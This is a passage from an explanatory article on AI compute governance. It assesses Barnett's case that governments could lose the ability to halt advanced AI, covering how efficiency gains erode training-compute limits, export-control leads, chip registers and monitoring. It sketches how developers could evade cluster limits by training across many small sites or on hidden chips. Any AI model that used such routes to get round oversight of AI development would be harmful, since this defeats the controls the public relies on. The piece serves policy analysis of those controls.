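Suppose a government forbids runs above 10²⁵ FLOP to keep this ability out of reach. A developer could still reach it within the limit after 2.1 years, or in less than seven months if the saving were sixtyfold a year. After about three and a half years at the slower rate, a Chinese company could reach it with 757 H100s, the most it may rent from a foreign data centre before the supplier needs a licence.

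The government can keep lowering its limit, but each reduction covers more people. In the first year the limit affects a few companies with tens of thousands of chips, and by the fourth it has to cover anyone with 400 or more.

The frontier still moves with compute, because a developer with more chips can use the efficient methods too. If one country has 16 times as much training compute as another and both know the same methods, it can still do 16 times as much useful training. In the example, useful training grows by 3 × 4.2 = 12.6 times a year, so the country with less compute needs

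ln(16) ÷ ln(12.6) ≈ 1.1 years

to reach the point where the leader is now. That is about 13 months, the same as the earlier estimate of China's lag on compute alone. By then the leader has moved on.

Export restrictions meant to preserve a lead can therefore remain effective longer than a fixed limit meant to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands. But faster progress in methods also shortens the lead. If the computing power needed fell sixtyfold each year, the same 16-fold advantage in chips would give a lead of only about six months.

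To track efficiency, officials could choose a fixed set of difficult tests and record each quarter the least computing power used to train a model that passes them. They should keep some of the questions secret so that developers cannot train a small model on the answers. They would also need to record any larger model that helped train the small one, because copying the larger model's answers can make training look more efficient than it is.

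### Training across many sites

A developer might also avoid a limit on large clusters by using many small ones. This is difficult because training needs fast links, and links between cities are much slower than those inside a building. One solution is to train a separate copy of the model at each site for a while, combine the changes, and repeat.

In the earlier example, a company that rents 700 H100s at each of ten sites would need about 14 months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If coordination between the sites wastes a quarter of the chips' work, the run would take 18 months. But if better methods cut the computing needed for the same result to a third each year, then after two years it would take about two months. Better methods can therefore make training across separate sites fast enough, even if the links between them never improve.

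Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, because a site with little memory cannot easily hold a large model while training it. Governments could also lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins, ask internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, or rely on intelligence agencies. He warns that a competent developer might disguise the transfers. Lowering the monitoring threshold is more dependable, but it brings many harmless laboratories under supervision.

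### The closing window

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI. He argues that governments could lose that ability before they decide to use it. His plan would forbid training runs above a threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that makes dangerous models cheaper to train. Rival countries would verify one another's compliance.

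Barnett considers some failures reversible, such as a flaw in the monitoring of chips, and others difficult to undo, such as the spread of chips to hidden sites. Progress in methods is almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn it, and so is the training of a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model, and the weights of the leading open models fit into about a terabyte, which is easy to copy. Barnett wants governments to prepare early because nobody can tell in advance when the last chance to act will pass.

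His argument is convincing for cheap preparations such as a register of chips. Sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, within two years a register of only new chips would cover about 84% of all the AI computing power ever sold. Starting the register two years later would leave about six times as much computing power unregistered. The register would still have gaps, and even a small one could matter, because 200,000 unregistered H100s, about 1% of the world's AI computing power in early 2026, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 15 days.

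It is less convincing for limits on research, which would have serious drawbacks from the first day. Officials would have to decide which ideas are too useful to publish, and might interview researchers regularly about their work. The limits would also delay useful AI, since a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper usually makes a medical one cheaper too. Barnett hopes to target general-purpose methods narrowly, but he acknowledges that countries would struggle to check one another for secret research, and that the limits would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

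American export restrictions help such a plan by keeping chips in fewer countries, but hurt it by encouraging smuggling, which puts chips where inspectors don't know to look. The restrictions also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would weaken Washington's power to act alone but need not prevent a joint agreement. As long as SMIC makes China's advanced processors and CXMT makes most of its HBM, inspectors with Beijing's permission could count new Chinese chips at a handful of factories.
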